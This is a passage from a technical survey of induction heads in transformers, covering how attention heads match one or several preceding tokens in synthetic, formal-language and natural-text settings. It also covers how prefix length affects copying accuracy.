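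A language model could also learn longer matching without visible plateaus. The synthetic chains have one fixed order, so every prediction benefits from the same new ability at once. In ordinary text, only some predictions depend on telling apart two earlier copies of the current token. A head that learned this might barely change the average loss, and many such changes at different times could produce a smooth loss curve.

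Researchers could test the synthetic account more directly with saved checkpoints from a language model's training. At each checkpoint, they would give the model random tokens and vary whether the second-latest token matches. If the model learns in the same order, attention to one-token matches should appear first and sensitivity to the second-latest token later. If that sensitivity depends on the head that copies from lag 2, removing the head should make the model treat one-token and two-token matches alike again.

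## N-gram heads in models trained on formal languages

In a Markov chain of order 2, matching the last two tokens is the correct method because the next token depends on exactly those two. Formal languages are a harder test because their rules can make the next symbol depend on something arbitrarily far back, so no fixed prefix length is always enough. In a transformer trained on such languages, Akyürek and colleagues found an n-gram head that matches the last two symbols.

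### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it produces symbols. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the new state. Finite automata describe the regular languages, the simplest class in the standard hierarchy of formal languages.

The automaton below has five states and six symbols. It starts in state 1 and, where it has two options, takes each with probability 1/2.

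| State | Possible symbols and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | a → state 2, b → state 4 |
| 2 | c → state 3 |
| 3 | d → state 2, e → state 1 |
| 4 | c → state 5 |
| 5 | d → state 4, f → state 1 |

The automaton can produce the string a c e b c d c f a c d c, which leaves it in state 3, so the next symbol must be d or e. It can't be f, because only state 5 produces f and the latest a or b was an a.

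Prefix matching wrongly predicts f here, because the last two symbols, d c, occurred once before and were followed by f. The last three, c d c, were also followed by f, and the last four haven't occurred before. A predictor that tracked the state would instead use the symbols that state 3 produced earlier, the e in third place and the d in eleventh, and give each a probability of 1/2.

More text doesn't solve the problem, because d c can repeat any number of times after the a or b that matters. In a long text, a two-symbol match on d c gives d a probability of about 1/2 and e and f about 1/4 each, whichever state the automaton is in.

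Svete and Cotterell note that finite automata define a strictly larger set of languages than n-gram models do. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) gives an example that is even less suited to matching than the automaton above. Its three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and its state is their running sum modulo 3, so changing any earlier symbol changes the current state.

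### In-context language learning and RegBench

Akyürek and colleagues call their task in-context language learning. A model reads several strings from an unknown language and must predict further symbols of the same language. Their dataset, RegBench, consists of randomly generated problems of this type.

Each automaton in RegBench has 4 to 12 states and uses 4 to 18 symbols from a shared set of 18. Every state has one to four outgoing edges, all equally likely, each with a different symbol and a different destination state. A problem contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton. Each string has 1 to 50 symbols, and the average problem is about 382 symbols long. The test automata do not appear in training, so a model can't rely on memorized transitions. It can still learn what the automata have in common, for example that no state has more than four possible successors.

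RegBench has two scores. Accuracy is the share of positions where the model's most probable symbol is legal in the language. The total variation distance (TVD) compares whole distributions:

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The TVD is 0 if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and 1 if they have no symbol in common. The example automaton shows why both scores are useful. After a c d c, the long-text prediction from two-symbol matching is 1/2 for d and 1/4 each for e and f, while the true distribution is 1/2 each for d and e. The top choice, d, is legal, so accuracy is perfect, but the TVD is 0.25 because a quarter of the probability is on f instead of e.

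Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, including recurrent and convolutional networks. Transformers did best on both scores, and most of the others did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had a lot of training data. No architecture did well with only one layer. Researchers still use RegBench to compare architectures, for example in *ZeroS* (2026), a paper on a more efficient form of attention.

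### A head that matches two symbols

To see how a transformer solves these problems, Akyürek and colleagues plotted the attention of an eight-layer model with one head per layer, trained on 2,500 problems. The heads in layers 2 and 3 are previous-token heads, so together they can supply each position with the two symbols before it.

The n-gram head is in layer 5. When the text ends in n h, the head attends to every symbol that came after an earlier n h.

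The plot also labels each symbol with the automaton's state, so the head's attention can be compared with state tracking. A head that tracked the state would attend to every symbol the current state had produced before, regardless of which symbols had led to that state. In the example string, it would attend to the e and the earlier d, whereas a two-token head would attend to the f. The layer-5 head did not appear to select symbols by state.

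The plot is direct but limited evidence of what one head attends to. It covers about 30 symbols in one sequence from one small model. The paper gives no average score for the head over the test set, and attention alone does not show how much the model's predictions depend on the head. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that attention plots have limits, and they support the same conclusion with two other kinds of evidence.

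### Probes find frequencies but not counts

A probe is a small network trained to read a particular quantity from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new data, the vectors contain that information in some form.

Each probe received the model's vector at one position, along with a query made up of the latest $n-1$ symbols and a randomly chosen next symbol. It had to predict how many times that next symbol had followed those $n-1$ symbols, what share of the time it had done so, or whether it had done so at all. The team trained a separate probe for every layer and reported the best one.

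All the architectures encoded single-symbol frequencies fairly well. Transformers encoded 2-gram and 3-gram frequencies much better than the others, and larger transformers were generally better at 3-grams. (A two-token match corresponds to a 3-gram in this numbering.) Transformers also better encoded whether an n-gram had occurred, but they had no clear advantage on raw counts.

The difference between frequencies and counts is what one would expect from a matching head. Its output is the same whether d followed three of four matches or 30 of 40, so it preserves the proportion but not the number of matches. Akyürek and colleagues do not make this argument, and other circuits could also compute frequencies.

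The probes do not connect the frequencies to the layer-5 head or show that the model uses them. The probes also have a hidden layer, so they may do part of the calculation themselves. Comparing architectures partly addresses this problem, since every architecture had the same kind of probe.

### How close the predictions are to n-gram models

The third kind of evidence ignores the inside of the model and compares its predictions with those of other predictors over the first 100 symbols of each test problem. Four of the comparisons matter most:

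- **A 3-gram model**, which counts what followed earlier copies of the last two symbols in the same problem and backs off to shorter contexts.
- **Baum–Welch**, a classical algorithm that tries to recover the hidden automaton. It alternates between estimating which states produced the strings and updating the transition probabilities to fit.
- **The true language**, meaning the actual next-symbol distribution of the automaton.
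- **A learned reweighting of n-gram statistics.** This small network sees only the frequencies of single symbols and of what followed the last one and the last two. It learns how to combine them from the same training problems as the transformer.

The 12-layer transformer's average distances from them were:

| Compared with | TVD |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
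| True language | 0.36 |

A shallower, two-layer transformer was closer to the 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25), so its predictions looked more like one-token matching. That fits a circuit that gathers symbols one layer at a time, although two layers can match two tokens if the first layer has enough heads.

Depth may also help when a model reuses its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared 12-layer transformers on RegBench with a looped model that repeats two distinct layers, for twelve layer applications in total. The looped model came closer to the true language, as measured by total variation distance (TVD), and its advantage was largest around the fourth string. Repeated layers could run the same previous-token head several times, but a lower TVD doesn't establish that this caused the improvement.

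Much of the 0.36 distance from the true language in the first 100 symbols could be due to unavoidable uncertainty, because no predictor can know the language early in a problem. A rough calculation from RegBench's ranges gives about 50 possible two-symbol paths through an average automaton, so after 100 symbols each has occurred about twice. Over whole test problems, a transformer trained on the same number of examples had an average TVD of 0.203 from the true language.

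Baum–Welch is a poor proxy for automaton inference in general. Akyürek and colleagues converted the automata into hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the probabilities of each symbol. The conversion needs one hidden state for every pair of automaton states, up to 144 in total, and Baum–Welch has to fit them to at most 100 symbols. It also settles on one set of probabilities, whereas the ideal predictor would average over all automata that could have produced the text. Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient general algorithm for computing that average. Early in a problem, the ideal predictor's output might look much like smoothed n-gram counts. A distance of 0.31 from Baum–Welch is evidence against a model using that algorithm, but the model could still be inferring the automaton in some other way.

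The learned reweighting has the opposite problem. It was trained on the same data as the transformer, so some of the similarity between their predictions may come from shared knowledge of RegBench and not from a shared method. For example, both could learn that all legal successors of a state are equally likely. If d has followed a context three times and e once, 3-gram counting gives 3/4 and 1/4, but a predictor that has learned this will move towards 1/2 each. Still, the result shows that single-symbol, 2-gram and 3-gram frequencies are enough to come fairly close to the transformer's predictions. Soft matching could supply some of the smoothing, though the paper does not test this.

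### Matching symbols or inferring the automaton

One probe result seems to favour automaton inference. Akyürek and colleagues used a probe to predict, from the model's vectors at two positions in the same problem, whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. The probe did better on transformers than on the other architectures. If the layer-5 head ignores the state, it is not obvious why the state should be readable from the model's vectors.

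A likely explanation is that the last two symbols usually reveal the automaton's state. RegBench's parameter ranges average 8 states, 11 symbols and 2.5 outgoing edges per state. In a random automaton of that size, each of the seven other states has about a 2.5/11 chance of allowing any given symbol. On average, about 1.6 of them could have produced the latest symbol, 0.4 the last two, and fewer than 0.1 the last three. (The state is harder to identify in automata with few symbols.) A model that only gathered the last two or three symbols would therefore contain much of the information a probe needs to identify the state.

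The n-gram frequencies help the probe too, since two positions with similar successors are probably in the same state. The paper compares transformers with other architectures, not with a probe that sees only the last few symbols, so it doesn't show that the transformers encode anything more about the state.

The same calculation explains why two-token matching works so well on RegBench. On most automata, the last two tokens are a good substitute for the state, so the model doesn't have to work out the transition table. It also explains why RegBench's average scores don't separate matching from inference well, because the two methods usually make the same predictions.

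Strings like the one from the example automaton would distinguish a model that matches two or three symbols from one that tracks the state. After a long text ending in a c d c, the matching model should give e and f about the same probability, while the state-tracking model should rule out f. Repeating d c more times before the end would make longer matches fail too. Researchers could also remove the layer-3 head from the 8-layer model. If the circuit works as the attention plot suggests, the layer-5 head should then fall back to matching one symbol. Akyürek and colleagues report neither test.

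The larger models may do more than count n-grams. With enough training data, transformers predicted the true distribution better than the n-gram models did. Better smoothing could explain this, as could partial tracking of the state in some problems. The attention plot comes from the 8-layer model and the TVD comparison from models with 12 and 2 layers, so an additional mechanism in the 12-layer model could have gone unnoticed.

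Theory gives another reason to expect approximations. Akyürek and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with bounded precision cannot recognise some regular languages. A transformer could still track the state of many small automata over 50 symbols, but the proof makes a general state-tracking algorithm less likely.

### Later evidence from pretrained models

Later studies have tested the same question on language models trained on ordinary text, with the synthetic sequences appearing only in the prompt. None of the studies below removes or directly examines the layer-5 head.

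Unlike the RegBench analysis, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) intervened on the induction heads, setting the output of every one to zero while the models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads are necessary for the task in these models. It is weaker evidence about prefix length, because the ablation removed all induction heads together.

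Gupta and colleagues compared language models with n-gram counting on random automata with three states and three symbols. In one task, the prompt shows 30 symbols, each followed by a 0 or 1 that depends on the automaton's state, and the model has to supply the last 0 or 1. The results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Testing every possible three-state automaton | 96.4% |
| 6-gram counting | 93.5% |
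| Best language model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 88.7% |
| 3-gram counting | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% |

Many of the language models scored close to 3-gram counting. This is consistent with matching only a few preceding tokens but doesn't prove it, since different methods can have the same accuracy. GPT-5 reached 96.7% when given a description of the task as a three-state automaton and instructed to reason step by step, so it could solve for the automaton explicitly but did not do so from the examples alone. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the comparison, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

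Two studies from 2026 used hidden Markov models, which can represent RegBench's automata. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open language models on 75 hidden Markov models. No single algorithm matched the language models' predictions everywhere. They excluded only one candidate, Baum–Welch, because it does well on short texts, whereas the language models improve gradually. This agrees with the RegBench result. The remaining candidates were two kinds of n-gram predictor and spectral methods, which estimate the hidden dynamics from the frequencies of one, two and three successive symbols.

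These n-gram predictors fit a regression from the last few symbols to the next one, so a good fit is evidence that recent symbols matter, but not that a head performs exact matching. Dai and colleagues also found that early layers contained information about the algorithms that later layers bypassed. The state-equivalence probe on RegBench could similarly have picked up information that the model didn't use.

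*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a pure matching account. The study gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. An ideal predictor of these sequences would track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' internal vectors, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the vectors contained more information about the belief state than the true next-symbol probabilities do, and a head that outputs only successor frequencies would not supply this extra information.

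They also replaced the belief state encoded at the last ten positions with a different one, which moved the model's predictions towards those that the new belief state implies. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. But the belief state includes the next-symbol probabilities, so the change in predictions could come from that part alone.

Longer matching remains possible here. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five symbols. Two of the families use only two symbols, so there are 32 possible contexts of length five, and each occurs about 600 times on average in 20,000 symbols. That is enough data for counting exact matches to work well. Balcells and colleagues tested whether short-range patterns could explain the probe results, but each symbol in their comparison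 sequences depended on at most the one before it. Vectors from the real sequences usually contained more belief information than vectors from the comparison sequences, which counts against one-token matching but not against matching four or five tokens.

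## Long-prefix heads in models trained on text

Some induction heads in models trained on ordinary text respond much more strongly when two or more preceding tokens match. The evidence comes from models ranging from a two-layer transformer to ones with several billion parameters, and it is less detailed for the larger models. Researchers can work out how many preceding tokens a model should compare for a Markov chain or a formal language, but ordinary text has no correct number, and a model trained on it can also use grammar, meaning and stored word statistics.

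### Causal scrubbing of a two-layer model

The closest look at the mechanism comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Its researchers studied a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each layer and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 attends mostly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 look like induction heads. (In this notation, 1.5 means head 5 of layer 1, and both counts start at zero.)

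A 2022 study used causal scrubbing to test whether these heads work as the one-token account describes. Causal scrubbing starts from a claim about which information a component uses, replaces all other information with values computed from an unrelated text, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

The evaluation covered only predictions after tokens where copying from the context usually beats a bigram table. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the loss on these predictions from 0.160 to 0.213. Each account's score is the share of this increase that it avoids.

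In the one-token account, the query contains only the current token, the key contains only what the previous-token head copied, and the value contains only the attended token. This account recovered 35%. The team then allowed the heads more information and scored the queries, keys and values both separately and together:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
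|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one-token account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the two tokens before each position | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of head 0.0 and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As before, but with simple rules in place of those full outputs | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

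Adding the two tokens before each position raised the total from 62% to 76%. This leaves two earlier tokens at the attended position to compare with the query, enough for a two-token match. Of the windows the team tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

The queries gained more than the keys did. This fits longer matching well, because a one-token match does not need older tokens in the query. The team also considered whether the keys make certain successors easier to attend to regardless of the query, which could explain the gain in the keys but not the gain in the queries.

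Scrubbing shows where the heads get their information but reveals much less about what they do with it. The scores compare average losses, so improvements on some predictions can hide worse results on others.

### Path patching and "long induction"

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood, removed that weakness. The model it studies has the same design and head numbers as the earlier one, so it is probably the same model.

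Path patching divides the model's computation into routes, such as from one token through head 0.0 into the key of head 1.5. The real text goes along the routes that a hypothesis calls important, and an unrelated text goes along all the others. The score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_H - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_0 - L|}$$

where $L$ is the original loss on a token, $L_H$ is the loss under the hypothesis, and $L_0$ is the loss when every route through the two induction heads carries the unrelated text. The absolute values keep gains and losses from cancelling. The test also covered all tokens, including those where induction is no help, so its percentages are not comparable with the scrubbing results.

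| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| One-token account | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens through all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also older tokens, enough for a three-token match | 55.2% |
| Also the attended token itself, in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call matching several tokens "long induction". They suspected it because head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens at once. In their hypothesis, the query depends on the current token and the two before it, and the key depends on the three tokens before the attended position. These are the tokens a three-token match requires, and three was the shortest window that performed well.

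Long induction added only 6.6 percentage points, while the last step added 18.3. The last step concerns a different behaviour of head 1.5, which the paper calls parroting. The head attends to some earlier tokens because they are the kind that tend to recur, whether or not the text before them matches. So even in this small model, much of what an "induction head" does is not induction.

The long account does better where induction is useful. On tokens of that kind, it left 0.219 of a baseline difference of 0.907 unexplained, which makes the proportion explained about 76%. On tokens where any copying from the context helps, the figure was only 46%. (The same comparison gives 44% for the full dataset instead of 55.2%, perhaps because it concerns head 1.5 alone.)

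One of the paper's examples also shows that a longer match can still mislead. An article says that a band played "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the model predicts "Folk" by induction. Comparing two tokens doesn't help, because "the" comes before both copies of "Newport". Distinguishing them requires the third token back, which is "played" for the first copy and "and" for the second.

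These percentages treat heads 1.5 and 1.6 together, so they don't show how much each head relies on older tokens. They also measure whether a set of routes is sufficient, so if two routes carry the same information, a hypothesis that includes only one of them can still score well.

### Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem to behave the same way on the standard test. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens, while head 5.5 needs only one. Both heads read the same residual stream, so the difference has to come from their weights.

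The idea came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a meaning that a person can recognise. The team trained one on the combined output of all the heads in the layer, which let them cut each feature's direction $d_i$ into one piece per head and estimate how much head $k$ contributes:

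$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

They then read the ten features with the largest share from each head. Both heads had a feature for "a hyphen comes next by induction". In the top example for head 5.1, four tokens before the hyphen matched an earlier passage, but only one did in the top example for head 5.5.

Inspecting ten features by eye gives only weak evidence, so the team ran four tests that do not use the autoencoder. The table's induction score is the average attention to the token that induction would predict.

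| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, one-token match | below 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| Induction score on random tokens, longer match | above 0.7 | somewhat higher than for one token |
| Direct effect on the correct token's logit as the match gets longer | rises sharply | nearly constant |
| Induction score on real text after cutting long matches to one token | falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | 0.43 |
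| Real text where the head attends strongly to some token | mostly long matches | mostly one-token matches |

The cut matches are the most convincing result. When the older token of a match was replaced with a random one, head 5.1 lost attention to the predicted token, while head 5.5 still attended to it. The loss in 5.1 therefore most likely comes from the broken match rather than from some other disturbance to the passage.

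The logit test matters because a head can attend to a token but copy little from it. When the match is longer, head 5.1 attends more and contributes more to the correct prediction. The test measures only the head's direct contribution to the output, not its effect through later layers.

The results don't show how many tokens head 5.1 compares, since the sharp change comes between one token and two. Two matching tokens might have been enough in the hyphen example, even though four matched. The team also didn't remove head 5.1 to see whether the model then gets worse at choosing between two earlier copies of the same token.

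GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family, also showed signs of both kinds of head in the random-token test, but the follow-up tests were not run on it.

### Heads in larger models that use earlier context

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at which copies the heads attended to. Head 1 attended most to the latest copy, head 6 attended most to the first, and head 4 attended to all of them about equally. Head 7 also spread its attention over all copies, but it attended to the tokens around each successor as well.

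These preferences alone reveal little about prefix length. The latest copy has the longest match with the current text because the match extends back through all the earlier copies, while a match with the first copy stops at the start of the text. Head 1 could therefore be responding to either match length or distance. Match length cannot explain head 6's preference for the first copy.

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the word order in the third copy. It still contained the same tokens, so a head that compares only one token should have kept attending to whatever followed them. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy, which means they use more than the current token.

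In a final test, the text contained three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, three times each in random order. Most of the heads attended more to successors from earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 attended evenly to all versions during the first three copies, then focused on the correct one. The paper interprets this as in-context learning, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

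A fixed matching rule explains part of that delay. In the paper's example order, A B A C B C A B C, the first A and the first B have no earlier copy to match. But the second A does, and a head that always compared two or three tokens should find that copy almost at once. The delay would be good evidence for learning if it held over many sequences, but the paper shows it only in attention maps for a single phrase.

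*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a follow-up that shares these two authors, tested the idea more systematically. Its sequences consist of random tokens arranged in repeating chunks, and the chunks themselves form larger repeating chunks. One of its examples has the small chunks α = a b c, β = b c a and γ = c b a, and combines them into larger ones such as β α γ and γ α β. Written out, these two are:

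- b c a a b c c b a
- c b a a b c b c a

The token after the `a b c` in the middle is `c` in the first sequence and `b` in the second. The token before `a b c` is `a` in both, so a head that matches literal tokens would have to compare five tokens to choose correctly.

The paper found what it calls adaptive induction heads, which learn to attend to the right successors, in all seven models it tested. These were three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and four models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families. The adaptive heads were in later layers than the static heads, which attended to successors without regard to the chunk. This fits the theory of how transformers gather tokens, because the model has had more layers to collect them by the time it reaches the later heads.

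### Which heads supply the earlier tokens

The same paper has the best evidence so far on where these heads get the earlier context. In it, probes trained on the output of each head predict whether the current chunk is the same as the one before. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes were right more than 90% of the time for some heads, including 13.4 and 14.8. Head 13.4 attends to the previous token, while head 14.8 attends to several preceding tokens, much like head 0.6 in Redwood's model.

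The researchers then removed head 13.4 and examined the effect on induction head 14.3 in the next layer. Head 14.3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the correct context.

If head 13.4 had been the only source of the preceding token, head 14.3 should have stopped finding successors completely. An earlier head probably already supplies that token, and 13.4 adds the token two places back, as in the design with stacked previous-token heads. The paper gives a similar interpretation.

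The experiment covers one pair of heads in one model, and it does not trace which tokens pass between them. Head 14.8 can't be part of this pair because it is in the same layer as 14.3, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. It could pass information to later heads, such as the adaptive head 19.3.

It is still unknown which earlier components give head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small its information about preceding tokens. Kissane and colleagues say they do not explain how attention patterns are computed. Their survey of the model identifies head 4.11, one layer below, as a previous-token head, so it is a natural candidate, but a two-token match would also need a source for the token two places back.

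Previous-token heads in real models are also less regular than in the theory. In the word "I've", Redwood's head 0.0 often skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a", it tends to attend two tokens back. A later head that compares what 0.0 has copied therefore compares the most recent useful token, which may not be the immediately preceding one.

### Separate types or a matter of degree

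Heads 5.1 and 5.5 look like two types of head, one for long prefixes and one for short ones. Alternatively, most induction heads may respond more strongly to longer matches and differ only in how steeply their response rises with match length.

The widest survey supports the second view. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. In 107 heads, a one-token match raised attention to at least three times its baseline. As the match got longer, attention grew by a further factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and declined in one. In one version of the measurement, attention pooled over heads was 1.72 times the baseline for one matching token, 3.80 times for two and 6.08 times for three.

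The survey probably misses heads like 5.1, because it selected the 107 heads by their response to a single matching token, which heads like 5.1 mostly ignore. Its evidence is also observational, so the extra attention may not be caused by the matching tokens themselves. Long matches in a novel tend to be names and set phrases, and the passages around them are often alike in other ways. The altered texts used on GPT-2 Small are better evidence of the cause, but for only two heads.

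The split is not absolute even in GPT-2 Small, because the induction scores of both heads rise with prefix length. In D'Angelo and colleagues' formula, attention grows exponentially with the summed match scores, so two heads with moderately different weights can look like different types once the BOS token competes for attention. Such competition is common. Oskin found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B went to "sinks" such as the BOS token.

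The evidence therefore fits a continuum better than two separate types, with heads 5.1 and 5.5 far apart on it. "Long-prefix induction head" remains a useful name for heads near one end. Kissane and colleagues do not report the pre-softmax scores, which could show whether 5.1 is a separate type.

### Literal tokens or richer context

A head can distinguish two earlier contexts without comparing their tokens one by one, because by the middle layers the residual stream also carries information about the topic, the speaker and the sentence structure. Two passages that share several tokens usually share these as well, so a head that compares topics could appear to be matching tokens.

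Literal matching is enough in some cases. Head 5.1 responds to the second matching token even when all the tokens are random and there is no topic to compare. The adaptive heads in Qwen2.5 also learned on random tokens.

Other results are hard to explain by literal matching. The follow-up paper on Qwen2.5 includes a text about San Antonio, where the writer saw the Alamo, and San Francisco. The text ends by saying that after seeing the Alamo, the writer realised "how much I liked San". The three copies of "San" follow different words ("visited", "and" and "liked"), so the last copy matches each earlier one by only one token. Static head 2.3 divided its attention about equally between "Antonio" and "Francisco". Adaptive head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio", and the paper reports the same pattern over 32 prompts. The mention of the Alamo is a likely reason. However, a head that always favours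 the first occurrence, as head 6 in layer 15 did with the Shakespeare phrase, would also attend more to "Antonio", so the order of the cities matters in this test.

Oskin found something similar in Mistral-7B. Thirteen heads in layers 15 to 22 were consistently among the best at predicting the next token by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. All thirteen responded more strongly to longer matches, but a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match agreed with them only about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads disagreed with the rule and were right. In those cases, the occurrence they chose usually matched only the current token, not the one before it. So match length influences these heads, but something else about the context can outweigh it.

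*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that language models copy by meaning as well as by token. In four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each, it distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name.

To find these heads, the researchers used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens came before a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then appeared again. They took each head's output at the last repeated token and inserted it while the model processed a prompt without the earlier copy. A token induction head should make the next token, "w", more likely. A concept induction head should also raise the probability of "ax", the token after that, because it carries the whole word. Heads' scores for these two effects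 were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

In Llama-2-7b, token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the last token of the next word. With the highest-scoring token heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate word lists. Disabling the concept heads impaired its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either type of head can copy them. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

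With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. In another experiment, the researchers took the output of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese, so the information these heads carry does not depend on the language.

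This division is about what a head copies, while the one between 5.1 and 5.5 is about how much of the preceding text must match, so a head could combine either kind of copying with either kind of matching. In the prompts that Feucht and colleagues used to score heads, random tokens came before the word, so even a concept head could locate it by literal matching. Literal matching helps less in the translation lists, where the word to translate appears in another language.

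Some heads have features of both token and concept induction heads. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept. Some of the concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training. Crosbie and Shutova describe the matching of induction heads in large models as "fuzzy". Even in Redwood's two-layer model, a first-layer head attends from "GOP" back to "Democratic" and "Party", which could let later heads match related words as well as identical ones.

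No one has yet tested head 5.1 for this kind of tolerance. The random replacements in GPT-2 Small removed both the literal match and the meaning. Replacing the earlier token with a close synonym would remove only the literal match. If 5.1 still attended to the same position, it would be comparing more than token identity.

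## How prefix length affects copying accuracy

Copying means reproducing an earlier string token by token. At each step, the model must find its place in the source and output the token that follows. A model that copies by matching finds its place using the tokens it has just written, so it can make mistakes where the source contains repeated text.

Suppose the source is "the cat saw the dog". After the first "the", a one-token copier finds two matches, before "cat" and before "dog". If it picks "dog", it skips three words. If it picks "cat" after the second "the", it returns to an earlier part of the source and may loop. Such mistakes tend to persist. Once the copier has written "the dog" too early, its last two tokens match the end of the source, so a longer match also points to the wrong position.

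### Accidental matches in random text

Take a context with 300 earlier tokens besides the right place, all drawn uniformly from 26 letters. Each position matches the latest $n$ letters by accident with probability $26^{-n}$, so the expected number of accidental matches is $\lambda = 300/26^n$. If there are $K$ of them and the copier divides its attention equally among all matches, the right place gets $1/(1+K)$. Treating $K$ as a Poisson variable, the average share is

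$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+K}\right] = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

| Prefix length | Accidental matches | Attention on the right place | 300-letter strings with no repeat of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 9% | none |
| 2 | 0.44 | 81% | almost none |
| 3 | 0.017 | 99.2% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 99.97% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 99.999% | 99.6% |

The third column is a rough accuracy per token. An accidental match still gives the right letter one time in 26, which raises the first figure from 9% to 12%. The last column shows why copying a whole string takes a longer prefix than getting most tokens right. A three-letter prefix is enough at 99% of steps, but 92% of strings contain at least one step where it is ambiguous.

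Vocabulary size matters as much as prefix length. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, a one-token prefix would have an average of 0.006 accidental matches. With only two possible tokens, a prefix would need about 14 tokens to be as precise as three letters.

Natural text is harder to copy than its large vocabulary suggests. If "the" makes up 5% of a 300-token passage, matching "the" alone leaves about 15 candidates, whatever the vocabulary size. Neighbouring tokens also depend on each other, so each extra matching token rules out fewer candidates than it would if tokens were independent. If "States" appears only after "United", for example, matching both words leaves the same candidates as matching "States" alone. Names, legal boilerplate and code can repeat for dozens of tokens, and a copier that matches fewer tokens than the repeated passage contains can't tell the copies apart.

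A language model can guess some words of natural text without copying, so only the accuracy it gains from having the source in the context is evidence of copying. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) therefore compares accuracy with and without the source.

### The n-gram copying construction

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by matching $n$ tokens. Their algorithm gives every source position $i$ a key computed from the $n$ tokens before it, and computes a query from the last $n$ tokens of the copy $y$:

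$$k_i = s(x_{i-n}, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad q_j = s(y_{j-n}, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

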